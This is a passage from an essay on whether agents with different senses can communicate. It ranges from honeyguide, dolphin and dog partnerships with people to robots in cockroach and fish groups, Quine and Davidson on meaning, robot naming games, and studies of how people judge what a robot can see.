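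*Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* summarises results that Mauricio Cantor and colleagues reported in 2023. When dolphins and fishers foraged in synchrony, the dolphins were nearly three times as likely to succeed and the fishers 17 times as likely to catch mullet. Part of the difference may be due to the presence of mullet, because dolphins have more reason to dive close to the fishers when a shoal is there. When fish are scarce or the timing is poor, the partnership may benefit only one side, or turn into theft.

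The dolphin's dive is useful to the fishers, but it is a signal only if dolphins dive this way because it brings down the nets. If they would dive this way anyway to catch mullet, it is a cue. It is also unclear whether the fishers signal to the dolphins. Pliny the Elder wrote nearly two thousand years ago that dolphins answered fishermen's calls, but in 2016 Spottiswoode told the University of Cambridge that she would love to know whether they do.

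Dogs that follow a pointing finger are a clearer case, because the person points in order to direct the dog. In the usual test, an experimenter hides food under one of two cups, points to the right one and lets the dog choose. Researchers also run trials without pointing, to check that the dog isn't finding the food by smell. In 2002 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that dogs did better than chimpanzees when a person indicated the cup, and that puppies with little experience of people also did well. They suggested that domestication had selected for the ability. Others later found hand-reared wolves that followed pointing and shelter dogs that did not, so upbringing matters too. In 2021 Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 eight-week-old puppies, which chose the right cup more often than chance from the first trials. Genetic differences accounted for over 40 per cent of the variation in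 how well the puppies followed pointing.

### What the partnerships have in common

These partners perceive and use their surroundings very differently, but each pair acts on a common object.

| Partners | A difference between their Umwelten | What both act on | What each side gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeyguide and honey-hunter | Wax is food for the bird but not for the person | A bees' nest | Wax and honey |
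| Grouper and moray | A narrow crevice is a barrier to the grouper and a passage for the moray | A hidden fish | A better chance of catching it |
| Dolphin and fisher | The dolphin can locate mullet by echo in water the fisher can't see through | A shoal of mullet | Scattered fish and a full net |
| Dog and person | The dog relies more on smell and sees fewer colours | A cup, a ball or a flock of sheep | Food or play, and help with work |

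Besides a common object, successful communication between species seems to require something to gain for each side, signals that are reliable enough, and a history of selection or learning that has connected the signal with the response. A fairy-wren that flees from another species' alarm call counts as an eavesdropper rather than a partner because the caller may have nothing to gain from its escape.

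A signal doesn't have to be right every time. Let $p$ be the probability that it is true, $b$ the benefit of acting on a true signal and $c$ the cost of acting on any signal. It pays to act when

$$p>\frac{c}{b}$$

Suppose a meerkat loses one mouthful of food whenever it runs for cover, and escaping a real predator is worth a thousand mouthfuls. It should then run even if only one alarm in 500 is true, so a drongo can give mostly false alarms and the meerkat should still respond. A honeyguide has to be more reliable to be worth following. A Hadza man who finds one nest every two hours by himself gives up about a quarter of a nest if he follows a bird for half an hour, so he should follow only if the chance that it leads to a nest is above 25 per cent.

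Honeyguides sometimes lead people to animals other than bees. *To Bees or Not to Bees* describes a belief among the Yao that a bird they fail to reward will later lead them to dangerous animals. The study finds it unlikely that the birds do this as punishment, but the belief gives honey hunters a reason to leave wax, which encourages the birds to keep guiding.

The honeyguides and the dogs show that some species communicate with each other, by the biologists' definition, and the groupers very probably do too. None of these partners needs to experience the common object as the other does. A honeyguide and a honey-hunter can communicate without the bird knowing how honey tastes or the hunter knowing what makes wax appetising. If the fourth premise of the argument from difference means that two agents must experience things alike to communicate, it is false. These cases don't affect the argument's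 third step, that a robot's experienced world, if it has one, differs from ours, but the honeyguide's world presumably differs from the hunter's too, and they still communicate.

If true communication required knowing what the other party's experience is like, few exchanges between people would qualify.

### Common ancestry and common needs

A more serious problem is that all these partners are animals. The defender can fall back on the weaker premise that communication needs only some overlap in experience. A honeyguide and a honey-hunter both get hungry, avoid being stung and can die. Perhaps they communicate because they have this much in common, and a robot has none of it. This argument is close to Fuchs's idea of conviviality.

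Common ancestry by itself doesn't seem to matter much for communication between species, and a history of interaction appears to matter more. Some birds and mammals communicate with each other, although their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. Octopuses and fish hunt together, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago, before any animal had eyes like theirs. Chimpanzees are far more closely related to us than dogs are, but in Hare's tests they were worse at using a person's pointing.

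Common needs matter more because they help keep signals reliable. A grouper that has just eaten stops shaking its head at morays, so a headshake is a good sign that the fish is ready to hunt. A honeyguide that always led people away from nests would get no wax from them. A robot has no hunger for its signals to reveal, and it loses nothing by misleading someone unless its designers arrange for it to. The designers can make its signals reliable by testing it and correcting its mistakes, but then the owners and engineers, not the robot, have a stake in whether the signals are true.

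This does not show that the needs have to be felt. A grouper's head-shaking would be just as informative if low energy reserves caused it directly, without any feeling of hunger. Studying pairs of animals can't settle whether the feeling is necessary, because every animal that has needs may also feel them. Researchers can replace one of the animals with a machine, which has no hunger and shares no ancestry with its partner.

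### Robots among cockroaches

Cockroaches rest together in the dark. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, compared groups of 16 cockroaches with groups of 12 cockroaches and four small robots. They put each group in an arena one metre across with two shelters, each large enough for the whole group. Cockroaches recognise one another mainly by touch and by the smell of the chemicals on their bodies, so the robots did not need to look like them. The researchers wrapped each robot in paper carrying the same concentration of these chemicals as a real cockroach.

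Cockroaches choose a shelter without a leader and without comparing the two. Each wanders about, rests when it finds a shelter, and stays longer if others are there. The model gives the rate at which a cockroach leaves a shelter as

$$Q=\frac{\theta}{1+\rho\left(\dfrac{x+\beta r}{S}\right)^{n}}$$

Here $x$ and $r$ are the numbers of cockroaches and robots under the shelter, and $S$ is the number of cockroaches it can hold. The highest rate of leaving, $\theta$, is greater for a lighter shelter. $\beta$ is the influence of one robot relative to one cockroach, and $\rho$ and $n$ determine how strongly the presence of others affects the cockroaches.

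An example with made-up numbers shows how a few robots can change where cockroaches gather. Let $S=16$, $\rho=15$, $n=2$ and $\beta=1$, with $\theta$ equal to 1 per minute in the dark shelter and 1.5 in the light one. With six cockroaches under each shelter, a cockroach stays for an average of 3.1 minutes in the dark shelter and 2.1 in the light one, so the group gradually gathers in the dark one. If all four robots rest under the light shelter, the average stay there rises to 4.6 minutes. Cockroaches then accumulate in the light shelter, and each new arrival makes the others stay longer.

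When both shelters were equally dark, the mixed groups of cockroaches and robots settled clearly on one of them in 28 of 30 trials. The researchers then made one shelter lighter and programmed the robots to prefer it. Groups without robots, when they chose a shelter, chose the lighter one in 27 per cent of cases, whereas mixed groups chose it in 61 per cent. In the other 39 per cent, the cockroaches drew the robots into the dark shelter, because the robots, like the cockroaches, stayed longer where they had company.

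A robot with no hunger, no ancestors and probably no experience can take part in a group decision with animals. It needs only to produce the few differences that matter in a cockroach's functional Umwelt and to respond to the cockroaches in turn. But its influence depends on an imitation of a smell that cockroaches already respond to, and that response evolved entirely through selection on cockroaches. The robots' success is also hard to call cooperation, since they led the cockroaches to the shelter the cockroaches liked less.

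### Bees in Graz and zebrafish in Lausanne

In a later experiment, described in *Robots mediating interactions between animals for interspecies collective behaviors*, Bonnet, Mills and colleagues (2019) used robots to link two species that never meet, honeybees in Austria and zebrafish about 700 kilometres away in Switzerland. The fish could swim either way round a ring, and the bees could gather at either of two robot terminals. EPFL's *Robots enable bees and fish to talk to each other* explains that a robot among the fish signalled with colour, stripes, acceleration and tail movements, while the terminals in the bees' arena used vibration, temperature and moving air. The robots recorded each group's behaviour, exchanged the information, and turned what they received into signals suited to their own animals.

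After 25 minutes, all the fish were swimming anticlockwise and all the bees had gathered at one terminal. One such outcome is weak evidence that the groups influenced each other, because two groups with two options each would match half the time by chance. Testing for influence requires repeated trials with and without the link. EPFL also reports that the groups took on some of each other's habits. The bees became more restless and clustered less than usual, and the fish kept closer together.

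Bonnet and colleagues established a physical coupling between bees and fish, two groups with very different Umwelten, and information passed through it in both directions. But by the conditions that the wild partnerships meet, the bees and the fish were not communicating with each other, because they had no common object. Anticlockwise corresponded to one terminal only because the engineers had paired them, and they could just as well have chosen the opposite pairing. The fish gained nothing from where the bees gathered. EPFL says the animals "talked" to each other and compares the robots to interpreters at a conference, but human delegates talk about something that matters to both sides, such as a border.

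### Influence and communication

Researchers who build robots to interact with animals distinguish between one-way and two-way influence. In *Active interactions between animals and technology*, Papadopoulou, Ball and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "biohybrid system" for cases in which the animal and the machine respond to each other. The term covers a live fish and a robot fish that react to each other's movements, but not a fish that flees from a remote-controlled model bird. *Closed-loop control of zebrafish behaviour in three dimensions using a robotic stimulus* notes that in most earlier experiments the robot followed a fixed programme, whatever the animal did.

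Responding to animals may help a robot influence them. In *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019) had a robot lure alternate between following a shoal of zebrafish and going against it, aiming to get the fish to accept it. The robot could not lead the shoal if it always followed, but it might soon become separated from the fish if it never did.

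Robots and animals can influence each other without communicating, as Walter's tortoises did with their headlamps. An animal's response to a robot also doesn't show what the robot is to the animal. *The creation of phenomena in interactive biorobotics* describes an experiment in which fish tended to approach a robot that had realistic colouring and beat its tail at a certain rate. This establishes how these fish react to this robot, but any claim about how they treat other fish, or whether they take the robot for one, needs further argument. Work in this field can also aim more at control than at conversation. Schmickl and Romano (2024), for example, write of using robots to "shepherd" animal societies without physically constraining them.

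In 1992, Axel Michelsen and colleagues described a mechanical honeybee that could produce a signal meaningful to live bees. A bee that has found food dances on the comb in the dark hive. The angle of her waggle run from the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the length of the run gives the distance. The researchers made a brass model, covered it in beeswax and had a computer move it through the dance. Bees that followed the model flew out and searched roughly where the dance indicated, though the model recruited fewer bees than a live dancer does. When the researchers changed the dance, the bees searched elsewhere.

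Unlike the cockroach robots, the model gave the bees information about something outside the hive. But it had no sensors for flowers, and the researchers had decided where to send the bees, so it seems more accurate to say that Michelsen's team communicated with the bees through a robot. The same applies to the honeyguides. They responded to recordings much as they would to a hunter, but nobody would say that the loudspeaker was communicating with them. An animal's response, however appropriate, therefore can't show that the thing it responds to is communicating.

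The difference lies in how the sender comes to produce the signal. A honey-hunter calls because calling brings birds, and stops when he has enough honey. The loudspeaker would play the same call even if there were no birds nearby. A robot could be more like the hunter if it learned for itself which of its actions bring a response and used them when the response was useful. This was one aim of the laboratory behind the bee experiment. The University of Graz's *Animal and robot Societies Self-organise and integrate by Social Interaction* describes robots that would adapt by evolutionary algorithms until they had learned the animals' "social language", and reports preliminary results.

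Such a robot would satisfy the learned version of the biologists' definition, at least as the sender, even though no one had told it what its signals were for. It would need a use for the bees' response, but it would not need feelings or a body like a bee's. An engineer could supply that use, for example by having the robot recruit bees to a field of clover and rewarding it for each bee that arrived. The bees would get nectar, and the clover would be an object that both the robot and the bees could detect and act on.

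## Shared words between agents with different senses

Most of the wild partnerships depend on signals that each serve one purpose. A Hadza man's whistle may bring a honeyguide, but he can't use it to tell the bird which of two nests he wants. Words can refer, so a speaker can use "duck" to pick out one thing among several, whether in a request, a question or a denial. If agents with different senses can come to share such words by acting on the same surroundings, coupling can support language as well as signalling.

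### The talking lion

People who doubt this often quote a remark from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He didn't explain it, and readers disagree about what he meant.

On the most common reading, words get their meaning from a form of life, the activities in which people use them. Lions don't trade, promise or tell jokes, so a lion's words would have no place in anything we do. This would support the argument from difference, and a robot that doesn't eat or sleep would be harder to understand than the lion. But lions also get hungry and look after their young, so it isn't clear why we couldn't understand one that said its cubs needed food.

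Other readers point to the lines just before the remark, where Wittgenstein describes a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions, who may have mastered the language and still not understand the people. He adds that the cause isn't ignorance of what the people are saying to themselves. On this reading, we could translate the lion's sentences but wouldn't see why it said them, and this wouldn't be because its experience is hidden from us.

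Daniel Dennett disagreed with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. He thought we could understand a talking lion perfectly well, but would learn little about ordinary lions from it, because language would make its mind so different from theirs. Similarly, if a robot speaks through a language model, we may learn little about the robot from what it says.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

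In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting when people agree. Quine called this radical translation.

The linguist can rule out many other meanings by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and seeing when people agree. If "gavagai" meant "white", they would also agree when they saw a white goat. But whenever people see a rabbit, they also see undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Someone who meant either of those would agree in all the same situations, and pointing at the rabbit also points at the other two. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the last one, but would first have to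 translate "the same", and could do so in a way that fits any of the three meanings. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

Quine's conclusion doesn't count against robots in particular, because he thought it also applied to neighbours who speak the same language. If he was right, people manage to communicate anyway.

Quine's method is harder to apply to robots. He described each situation by how it stimulates a person's nerve endings, and compared speakers by their responses to the same stimulation. But no two people have exactly matching nerve endings, and a robot has none. Quine later stopped requiring speakers to share stimulations. His former student Donald Davidson proposed starting instead from the things in the world that cause the stimulations.

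### Triangulation

Davidson developed this proposal into an argument about thought, which he called triangulation:

1. A thought has to be about something in particular.
2. A creature's response to a table has many causes, including the table, the light from it and the activity in the creature's eyes.
3. If the creature is alone, nothing makes its response about one of these causes rather than another.
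4. If a second creature responds both to the table and to the first creature's response, the causes of their responses meet at the table.
5. So a creature can have thoughts about tables only if it has interacted with another creature in this way.

The second creature also makes mistakes possible. If a solitary animal runs from sticks as well as snakes, we can say that it runs from long thin things and has made no error. But if a companion that usually runs when it does stays put beside a stick, the difference could give the animal a reason to think it was wrong. Davidson held that nothing can have thoughts without some grasp of the possibility of being wrong, and that a creature gets this grasp only through language.

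The fourth premise suits agents with different senses. The light reaching a woman's eye is very different from the laser pulse returning to a robot, but both come from the same table. Davidson accepted that animals without language also form such triangles. A grouper and a moray, for instance, respond to each other and to the same hidden fish.

Critics object that the triangle doesn't pick out the table, because the lamp above it and the table's front surface are also common causes of both creatures' responses. The lamp is a minor problem, since the responses follow the table if someone carries it into the garden. But the front surface moves with the table, just as the rabbit's parts move with the rabbit. To respond to the whole table rather than its surface, the creatures would apparently already have to think of it as a table, which is the thought that triangulation is supposed to explain.

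Davidson replied that he wasn't trying to build thought out of something simpler. He thought that language, thought and the idea of error arise together, and that we lack good words for the stages between a creature that has none of them and one that has all three. Defenders such as Claudine Verheggen add that Davidson was identifying what thinking requires, and that a requirement can be genuine even if we can't describe it without mentioning thought. This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain how an engineer could get two machines that point at things to mean something by pointing.

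### How infants learn what a word refers to

Infants go through some of the stages that Davidson found hard to describe. Joint attention begins at about nine months, months before most infants can say more than a few words. Tanaka notes that at around the same time they start showing toys to people and hiding them, as if testing whether others see what they see. Tanaka interprets this to mean that the object stops being tied to the infant's own viewpoint and becomes something that the infant and other people can both see.

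Joint attention also helps infants work out what a word refers to. In an experiment that the psychologist Dare Baldwin published in 1991, each infant played with one new toy while the experimenter looked at another in a bucket and said a new word. When someone later used that word to ask for a toy, infants of 18 or 19 months tended to choose the one from the bucket. If they had linked the word to what they were looking at when they heard it, they would have chosen the toy they had been playing with.

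This suggests that a child can take part in a triangle before having much language, and can use the triangle to acquire more. It doesn't show when the child first has a thought in Davidson's sense. It also leaves open how much of the skill depends on a human brain, which researchers can test by giving machines a similar task.

### The naming game

In the 1990s Luc Steels began designing what he called language games, in which artificial agents start without a common vocabulary and have to develop one. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes early versions in which agents in a virtual space learned words for other agents' positions, though their "perception" was only coded information.

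Steels and Belpaeme, in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, used a version about colour. Each agent has its own colour categories, its own words and a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of each link between a word and a category. One round goes as follows:

1. **Choose.** Both agents see the same few colour samples, and the speaker secretly chooses one.
2. **Name.** The speaker finds a category that fits this sample and none of the others, and says the word with the strongest link to it. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables and gives the link a strength of 0.5.
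3. **Guess and point.** The hearer finds the category with the strongest link to that word, and points to the sample that fits it best.
4. **Correct.** If the hearer is wrong or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the right sample. The hearer links the word to a category that singles out this sample, at a strength of 0.5, and creates a new category if necessary.
5. **Update.** After a success, both agents strengthen the link they used by 0.1. The speaker also weakens the word's links to other categories by 0.1, and the hearer weakens the links between other words and the category it used. After a failure, both weaken the link they used by 0.1.

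Suppose agent A has a category for yellow but no word for it. Agent B has only a broad category for pale colours, which fits white best but also includes yellow.

In round 1, the samples are yellow, dark blue and dark red. A chooses yellow and invents the word "wabo" for it. B doesn't know the word, so A points to the yellow sample, and B links "wabo" to pale colours. In round 2, the samples are yellow, white and dark blue. A says "wabo" for yellow again, but B points to white. A corrects B, and B creates a category for yellow because its category for pale colours can't separate yellow from white. In round 3, B becomes the speaker and says "wabo" for yellow, and A points to the yellow sample.

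| After round | Result | A's link from "wabo" to yellow | B's link from "wabo" to pale | B's link from "wabo" to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0.4 | 0.5 | none |
| 2 | Failure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Success | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In round 2, B drew a new distinction because A used a word for it. The same round illustrates how Steels and Belpaeme answer Quine. Two agents may use a word successfully for a long time while one means "bright" and the other "yellow", but they will disagree once they meet a bright object that isn't yellow. This answer also works for "white" and "rabbit", but it can't work for "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts", because both apply in exactly the same situations.

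Steels and Belpaeme let ten simulated agents play about 10,000 rounds, each with four samples from a set of 1,269 standard colour chips. The agents succeeded in up to 90 per cent of rounds, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. Agents that practised only by telling colours apart on their own learned to do so almost perfectly, but their categories differed. Naming made the categories within a group much more alike, but separate groups still ended up with different categories and words.

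Agents must also update the strengths. According to *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020), if agents only invent and adopt words, their categories never align and their vocabularies become enormous.

All of these agents perceived colours exactly the same way, so the simulation can't show that agents with different senses can agree on words. In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson similarly criticised the model for leaving out much of the variation among people.

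### Two robots and a yellow duck

In *The grounded colour naming game* (2009), Bleys, Loetzsch and colleagues put the agents into humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. Two robots stood in an office in front of two to four objects from a set of 20 that included buckets, foam bricks and toy animals. Each robot used its own camera, so angle, distance and light affected the colour it recorded.

The table gives the LAB values of the colours that two robots recorded in one scene. The numbers stand for lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow.

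| Object | First robot | Second robot | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow duck | 50.5, 26.7, 39.6 | 62.2, 27.9, 52.5 | 17.5 |
| Blue object | 35.5, 7.7, −40.7 | 35.6, 7.2, −39.0 | 1.8 |
| Blue-green object | 51.2, −17.1, −14.0 | 52.8, −20.1, −11.3 | 4.3 |

The robots disagree most about the duck. For its distance,

$$\sqrt{(62.2-50.5)^2+(27.9-26.7)^2+(52.5-39.6)^2}\approx 17.5$$

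But the duck is about 69 units from the most similar object in the first robot's records, and about 80 in the second's. So either robot could hear a word for the duck's colour and choose the duck. Their records don't have to match, as long as the differences between robots are small compared with the differences between objects.

Bleys and colleagues measured the effect of the different views by comparing games in which each agent used its own robot's camera with games in which both used the same camera's data. With English colour categories, agents succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, and separate cameras reduced this only slightly. Ten agents that developed their own categories did better, mainly because they ended up with more categories, about 20.

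Here the two views differed by only 6.7 units on average, and the office lighting was constant. In ordinary daylight and shadow, the same object might have looked much more different to the two robots. Position may be harder to agree on than colour, because a cup on one robot's left may be on the other's right. *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition* (2016) reports that humanoid robots learned English spatial words from robot tutors without access to the tutors' internal models of the scene.

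The agents' colour categories sometimes differed considerably from ours. Bleys and colleagues tested the agents on 86 colour chips that English speakers name consistently. Agents that had learned English colour words from another agent, with each using its own camera, named about 73 of the chips as English speakers do. Agents that had developed up to eight categories of their own matched English speakers on only about 46. So robots that agree with one another may still categorise colours differently from people, and to share our words they have to learn them from someone who already uses them as we do.

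### One agent hears and the other sees

Two robots with the same kind of camera perceive in much the same way. Later researchers have used neural networks to study agents that perceive differently. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) cites work by Mahaut and colleagues in which several different image-processing networks learned a common code. Its own agents learn only from how well messages fit what each of them sees, with no reward for being understood.

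In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) trained pairs of networks in which the sender received sounds and the receiver received images. The sender might receive the sound of a dog barking and send a string of ones and zeros, which the receiver used to choose the picture of a dog from several pictures. For comparison, they also trained pairs in which both networks received sounds.

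With 50 bits per message, the mixed pairs chose correctly 85 per cent of the time and the sound-only pairs 87 per cent. With 5 bits, the mixed pairs fell to 70 per cent, while the sound-only pairs stayed at 87. Having different senses made communication less efficient but didn't prevent it.

The sender's messages roughly referred to something both networks could detect, but they also reflected pitch, which only the sender could hear. Low-pitched sounds tended to produce similar messages.

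The code didn't work at first with a new receiver. Pitzer and Mihai took a sender that had been trained with a seeing receiver and paired it with a hearing receiver from another pair. Accuracy was 9 per cent, no better than guessing. After 15 more passes through the training data, accuracy was 75 per cent with the new receiver and 78 per cent with the old one. After 100 passes, it was 84 per cent with the new receiver but 71 per cent with the old one.

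The receiver's replies bore almost no relation to the sender's messages, so each network had its own code. The researchers trained the two together, with a program that signalled when they were right. A robot and a person in a kitchen have no such program and would have to rely on pointing or asking.

### Agreement without a common meaning

Successful communication alone doesn't show that two agents mean the same thing by a word. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put simulated agents in separate environments to represent agents that perceive very differently, such as people and machines. The sender sees the state of its environment and sends a signal. The receiver chooses an action that the sender can't see, and both then learn whether it was right.

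Suppose two agents, A and B, must press the left button when a light is red and the right button when it is green. A sends "timo" to mean that the light is red, and B has learned to respond by pressing left. B sends "timo" to mean that the light is green, and A has learned to respond by pressing right. They never make a mistake, so neither has a reason to change, even though they use the word in opposite ways.

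A third agent can prevent this. Let $S_A$ be the meanings that A gives signals when it sends them, and $H_A$ the meanings it gives them when it receives them. If A and B always succeed, then

$$S_A=H_B\qquad\text{and}\qquad S_B=H_A$$

A and B can succeed with each other even if $S_A$ doesn't equal $H_A$. But if both also succeed with C, which can't tell who is sending, then $S_A=H_C$ and $S_B=H_C$. So $S_A=S_B=H_A$, which means A uses each signal the same way whether it sends or receives it. The same holds for B and C.

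In simulations by Kondylidis and colleagues, every group learned to coordinate perfectly, but some pairs did so while giving the same words different meanings, and those agents then failed to coordinate with newcomers. Agents were guaranteed to share meanings only when there were at least three of them and each could interact with all the others.

Davidson's triangle has only two creatures, but both respond to the same object. Kondylidis's agents had no common object, so a pair could misunderstand each other without noticing. Pointing at the yellow sample in the naming game serves much the same purpose as Kondylidis's third agent. A person living alone with a robot is also in a pair, but both can point at things. Hidden misunderstandings are more likely with words such as "tired" or "soon", whose meanings neither can point to.

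### What the experiments leave open

None of these games shows what colours are like for an agent, if they are like anything. Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could still use the word with each other even if the boxes held different things, or if some were empty. The robots agree about the duck in the same way, since their success depends only on whether they pick out the same object.

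The designers also gave the agents the game itself, including turn-taking, pointing, a willingness to cooperate and a rule for learning from mistakes. Infants have to develop these abilities, and Davidson thinks how they do so is a large part of what needs explaining. The experiments therefore show that agents which already have something like joint attention can use it to build a vocabulary, but not that coupling to one environment produces joint attention.

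Ziemke quotes Winfried Nöth's argument that a machine's signs ultimately refer to purposes outside it, because its designers and users set its goals. This fits the naming game, since an agent that never learns "wabo" faces no consequences. The argument is weaker in general, because parents and teachers also set many of a child's goals. Jordan Zlatev thinks that a robot with a body, relationships and development like ours could possibly mean something by its words.

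In *Language and the game of life*, a reply to Steels and Belpaeme, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a different objection, that colours are not typical categories and that language is more than naming. A person can say that the duck isn't in the bath or will be dry tomorrow, and pointing at ducks can't explain what "isn't" or "tomorrow" means. The naming game is good evidence that agents can agree on words for visible things, but not that they could acquire the rest of language in the same way.

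### Robots that learned their words from text

Since the first naming games, many engineers have moved from having robots invent words to giving them human words, by connecting a language model to the robot's cameras and motors. Tanaka describes Alter3, a humanoid that uses GPT-4 to pose for a selfie or act like a ghost on request, though neither the model nor the robot helped establish what "ghost" means.

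Research on colour words has changed in a similar way. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) contrasts older agents, which developed colour names from scratch, with NeLLCom-Lex, a 2025 system whose agents start with human colour names. Starting with human names makes it easier to study how the meanings of existing words change.

Philosophers disagree about whether words learned from text can refer. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech but could still talk about elms, because others in his community could tell them apart. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a language model's words might refer for a similar reason, since those words come from people who have dealt with the things themselves. Davidson would probably have disagreed. In an essay on Turing's test, he argued that nobody can tell from a machine's typed answers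 alone whether it means anything by them, because meaning depends on how its words connect with things in the world.

A robot with a camera can have some of these connections. If it fetches the duck when someone asks for it, the robot and the person are using the word for the same object, and they can correct each other. The robot usually lacks the history, though. Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke argued in 2024 that language models' reliance on text causes several of their weaknesses, including their need for so much data, and that machines should learn language as children do, through interaction in a particular setting.

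*Lexical Consensus* (2026) studies agents that receive made-up labels from outside and must learn to connect them with what they perceive. It examines whether a new word can become stable, work in both directions (from thing to word and from word to thing) and be shared by several agents, and how much this depends on whether the things it names look alike.

A household robot could be given the same test with a word from its own home. Suppose a family calls its chipped green mug "Gerald". A language model can use the name for the rest of a conversation after hearing it once, but may not retain it afterwards unless its designers have given it a memory. If a robot remembered the name the next week, asked for the mug by name, and handed it to a visitor who had also learned the name, the robot would have acquired at least one word through interaction.

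## What people and robots understand of each other in the same place

Suppose the family asks its robot for Gerald, the mug, which is behind the bread bin. The robot has learned the name and could recognise the mug, but the bin blocks its cameras' view. If the family assumes the robot can see the mug, its failure to find it will look like a fault. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke argue that such misjudgements are a special difficulty for social robots. To talk to a robot about things in a room, people have to judge what it knows or believes about those things from what it has sensed, and most people don't know how its senses work. A robot can have such a belief in a functional sense, by storing the mug's position and acting on it.

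It can be hard to tell from a robot's body what it has detected. People judge what someone sees partly from where that person's eyes point, but a robot's eyes may not be its cameras. The humanoid robot Nao has cameras in its forehead and near its mouth, while its eyes contain coloured lights. If such a robot's eyes turned towards a mug, an onlooker could not reliably tell from this whether it had seen the mug.

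### A cup at the end of the table

*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical wrong guess. A robot is tidying the middle of a table. A person watching a video at the right-hand end gets thirsty and asks, "Can you pass the cup?" The person had left the cup at the left-hand end.

A human helper would probably have noticed the cup, because people can see across more than 180 degrees. The humanoid robot Pepper can see across only 54.4 degrees. At a distance $d$, its camera takes in a strip of width

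$$2d\tan(27.2^\circ)\approx 1.03\,d$$

If the robot's camera is one metre from the middle of a 1.82-metre-wide table, the robot cannot see about 40 centimetres at each end. It can turn its head to search for a cup at the left end, but if it looks right first, the person will wonder why and may want an explanation. In an earlier study by members of the same group, participants assumed that the robot could see the cup. Someone who knew about its narrow view could have specified "the cup at the left end".

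Wang and colleagues then tested ways of showing people what Pepper can see. Their 41 participants built a model aeroplane from parts on a table in front of the robot. If they thought Pepper could see the part they needed, they asked for it; otherwise, they said they would fetch it themselves. Nobody told them whether they had guessed right. They wore headsets that could add virtual objects to the scene.

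| What the headset added | Correct guesses | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 9.6 seconds |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 seconds |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 seconds |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 seconds |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the robot's view | 95% | 11.4 seconds |

Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the result without any aid is only weak evidence that people did better than that. Yet they were about as confident without an aid as with one, rating their confidence at 5.7 out of 7. Some people mistook the panels, which covered what the robot couldn't see, for beams lighting up what it could.

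The 95 per cent figure needs some caution because it probably means that 19 out of 20 people were right. The percentages fit one guess per person in each condition, and only about half of the participants saw the blocks on the table. The blocks and the panels also always came last, after participants had had some practice. Still, marking the table seems sensible, because it shows the limits of the robot's view where the person has to decide.

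### A robot behind a curtain

People may also learn what a robot can sense by watching it. Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested this in *Do You See what I See?* by showing 155 participants videos of the robot Pepper. In each video, someone put a ball in one of two baskets in front of the robot, drew a curtain between them, and moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants glanced at before either arm moved, which indicated where they expected it to point.

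When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who glanced at an arm expected Pepper to point to the old basket, as a person who hadn't seen the move would. When the curtain was transparent, six expected it to point to the new basket and four to the old one. So people readily assumed that the robot couldn't see through an opaque curtain, but were unsure whether it could see through a clear one. In another version, where the baskets made distinctive noises, Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight people who glanced at an arm expected the robot to hear the move. But according to the article, these people glanced to the side that, by its own explanation, would mean the opposite, so this result is hard to use.

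The researchers then showed people a robot that defied human expectations. It pointed correctly despite the opaque curtain, or failed despite the clear one. On the first trial, 26 per cent of predictions were right. This rose to 64 per cent on the second, after people had seen the robot respond once, and was 69 per cent on the fifth. Some people may not have learned about the robot's eyesight, though. The ball changed sides on every trial, so they could also have done well by expecting the robot to switch arms each time.

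When people were told in advance what the robot could sense, 63 per cent of their predictions were right, compared with 44 per cent when they were not told, but this difference was not statistically significant. The information did make a significant difference, of 42 percentage points, when the curtain was opaque. On average, only 38 per cent of participants made a usable glance in each trial, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit in the other trials.

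People may also expect a robot to keep track of what *they* know. A first-order belief is about things, such as that the cup is behind the laptop, while a second-order belief is about someone's belief, such as that Anna thinks the cup is in the cupboard. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) argues that robots act mainly on first-order beliefs and lack a working theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to others. A robot without this ability might correctly report that the cup is behind the laptop but fail to predict that Anna will look in the cupboard. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, model people's mental states to reduce false beliefs when people and robots work together.

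### In the room or on a screen

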